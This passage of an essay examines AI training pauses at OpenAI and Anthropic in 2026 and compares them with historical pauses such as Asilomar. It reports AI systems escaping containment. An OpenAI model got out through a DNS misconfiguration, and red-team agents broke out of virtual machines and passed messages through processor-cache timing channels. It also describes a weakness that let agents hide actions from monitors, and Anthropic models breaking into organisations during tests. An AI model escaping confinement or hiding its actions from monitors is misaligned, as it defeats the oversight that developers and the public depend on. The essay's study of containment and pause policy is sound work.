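OpenAI was more specific about security. Many tasks involving its new model, Astra, would stay paused "until they are fully migrated and enhanced to meet the new security bar". The company designed the new controls so that breaching one part of the system would not be enough to reach the internet. It also expanded its monitoring, and staff were expected to pause an activity if a monitor reported a likely breach of a critical boundary and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An outside inspector could check rules like these far more easily than "more evidence of alignment".

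The controls soon failed. On 20 September a model in training got out through an error in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. It reached a chatbot run by another company, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The August design was meant to keep any single mistake from letting a model out, but one apparently did. OpenAI paused frontier training again, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

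Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI described its work during the pause in a post of 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had already replaced the live internet with an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web in which models could practise browsing. During the pause it had teams of agents attack its defences. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens.

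A few services still had outside connections for jobs such as logging, and the agents found "vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", according to the post quoted by Business Standard. Some agents broke out of the virtual machines meant to isolate them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes how others passed messages between separate machines by changing what was stored in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

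OpenAI fixed the faults and concluded that it had found no way out that its agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This wording allows for a difficult escape route that agents could hide, and for an easy one that the monitors would detect. OpenAI may have good reason to accept both, since a monitor that catches an escape quickly can limit the damage. But it published this standard three weeks after deciding that it had met it. A stricter standard would have required a new team of agents to attack the repaired system and fail.

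The pause produced a test that OpenAI can use again. According to the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company has made large-scale attacks by its own agents part of the safety cases used to decide whether frontier training goes ahead. After Asilomar, too, an improvised halt led to a standing procedure. But the test can reveal only the weaknesses that the attacking agents find, and TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI admits more powerful models may find weaknesses nobody knows about yet.

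Outsiders could check only some of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The makers of the affected open-source software could check OpenAI's reports of particular bugs, which is useful but a narrower task than judging whether training was safe to resume.

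One restriction is still in place. OpenAI will train frontier models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Engadget notes that the company didn't say what those safeguards would be. If the practical argument is right, this restriction will last. It might, but mainly because keeping it is a small burden for OpenAI, which says its models don't need the live internet for training.

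### Anthropic's halts and its six-week delay

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because no incident caused it. Dario Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", WPXI reports. Pretraining of the next model, due to start in November, will wait at least until January. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and running its most sensitive models on restricted clusters. Before using new training methods, it is checking whether they would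 make models harder to monitor. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

These are sensible uses of six weeks, and they partly answer Amodei's old question about what anyone would do with a pause. But the number of problems fixed doesn't indicate how many remain, and only Anthropic knows how much progress would be enough.

| Pause | Stated condition for resuming | When work resumed | Who judged | Outside check |
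|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest run, August | "More evidence of alignment" | 28 August | OpenAI | No outside approval required |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September | Confidence in additional safeguards | 1 October | OpenAI | Researchers had not verified its patches |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November | Satisfaction with progress on safety | January at the earliest | Anthropic | Evaluators inside the company, with no known veto |

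OpenAI now has a formal process for such decisions. It explained in November that its Safety Advisory Group may review them and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with the kind of outside evaluators he called for in September. These evaluators might be able to tell the public whether the January decision was reasonable. Amodei's proposed law would give regulators the final say.

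None of these pauses became permanent, although their conditions were vague. Each company could end its own pause, had strong commercial reasons to end it, and faced rivals who had not stopped. If anything, the companies risked restarting too soon, as OpenAI arguably did in August. But commercial pressure may be weaker than people assume. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so investors evidently didn't panic. One day's price is weak evidence, though, because the essay contained other news and the company had been listed for less than two weeks.

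### How much the history can tell us

Barnett's examples make seven cases if each counts once and American nuclear power is left out. In three of the seven (43%), the pause led to a lasting ban. These were cloning, heritable editing and German reactors. Even if the seven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 10% to 82%. They aren't a random sample, because Barnett chose them knowing how they had ended. A pause that a laboratory quietly lifted after a month is also less likely to be recorded or remembered than a lasting ban.

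These cases refute the claim that people must write an exit condition before a pause starts. Scientists at Asilomar wrote graded rules during a pause, and American officials wrote the gain-of-function framework during another. In both cases, somebody had the job of writing the rules, and powerful groups wanted to resume the work. Where a pause lasted, there was often little demand for the technology, or people objected to it for reasons that no safety test could address. Few parents need cloning to have a child, and many people would oppose it even if it were perfectly safe.

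AI resembles recombinant DNA more than cloning because demand for it is enormous. This supports Katja Grace's view that people wouldn't forget to resume something so valuable. It is less reassuring for people who fear extinction, because the same demand creates pressure to set weak conditions for resuming and to declare that developers have met them.

The biologists at Asilomar also had a much easier hazard to test. By the rule of three, if none of 300 million cells survive, the survival rate is below one in 100 million with 95% confidence. A millilitre of thick bacterial culture contains about a billion cells, so this test needs less than a third of a millilitre. By comparison, OpenAI's largest test of GPT-6 Astra covered 54,218 tasks. Bacteria also don't recognise a test and behave differently in it, and competition between developers doesn't make a feeble strain stronger each year.

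Scientists could also begin with the mildest experiments, watch for harm, and loosen or tighten the rules in response. OpenAI's failure in September was similarly recoverable, and the company contained the incident and strengthened its defences within two weeks. It worked out how to confine a model without needing to know whether the model was aligned. Confinement may keep working for somewhat more capable models if equally capable attackers keep testing the defences. But a superintelligence could be better at finding a way out than any system available to test those defences, and its first escape might not be recoverable.

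OpenAI's leaders say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. If they mean it, they would have to accept a permanent pause should the research fail. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The companies' pauses of a few weeks are not evidence against him, because they all dealt with security faults and habits in models people already had. A government could copy Asilomar and start a pause by giving a committee a deadline to write the rules. But for superintelligence, the committee might reach its deadline without a test that works, and would have to say so and ask for more time.
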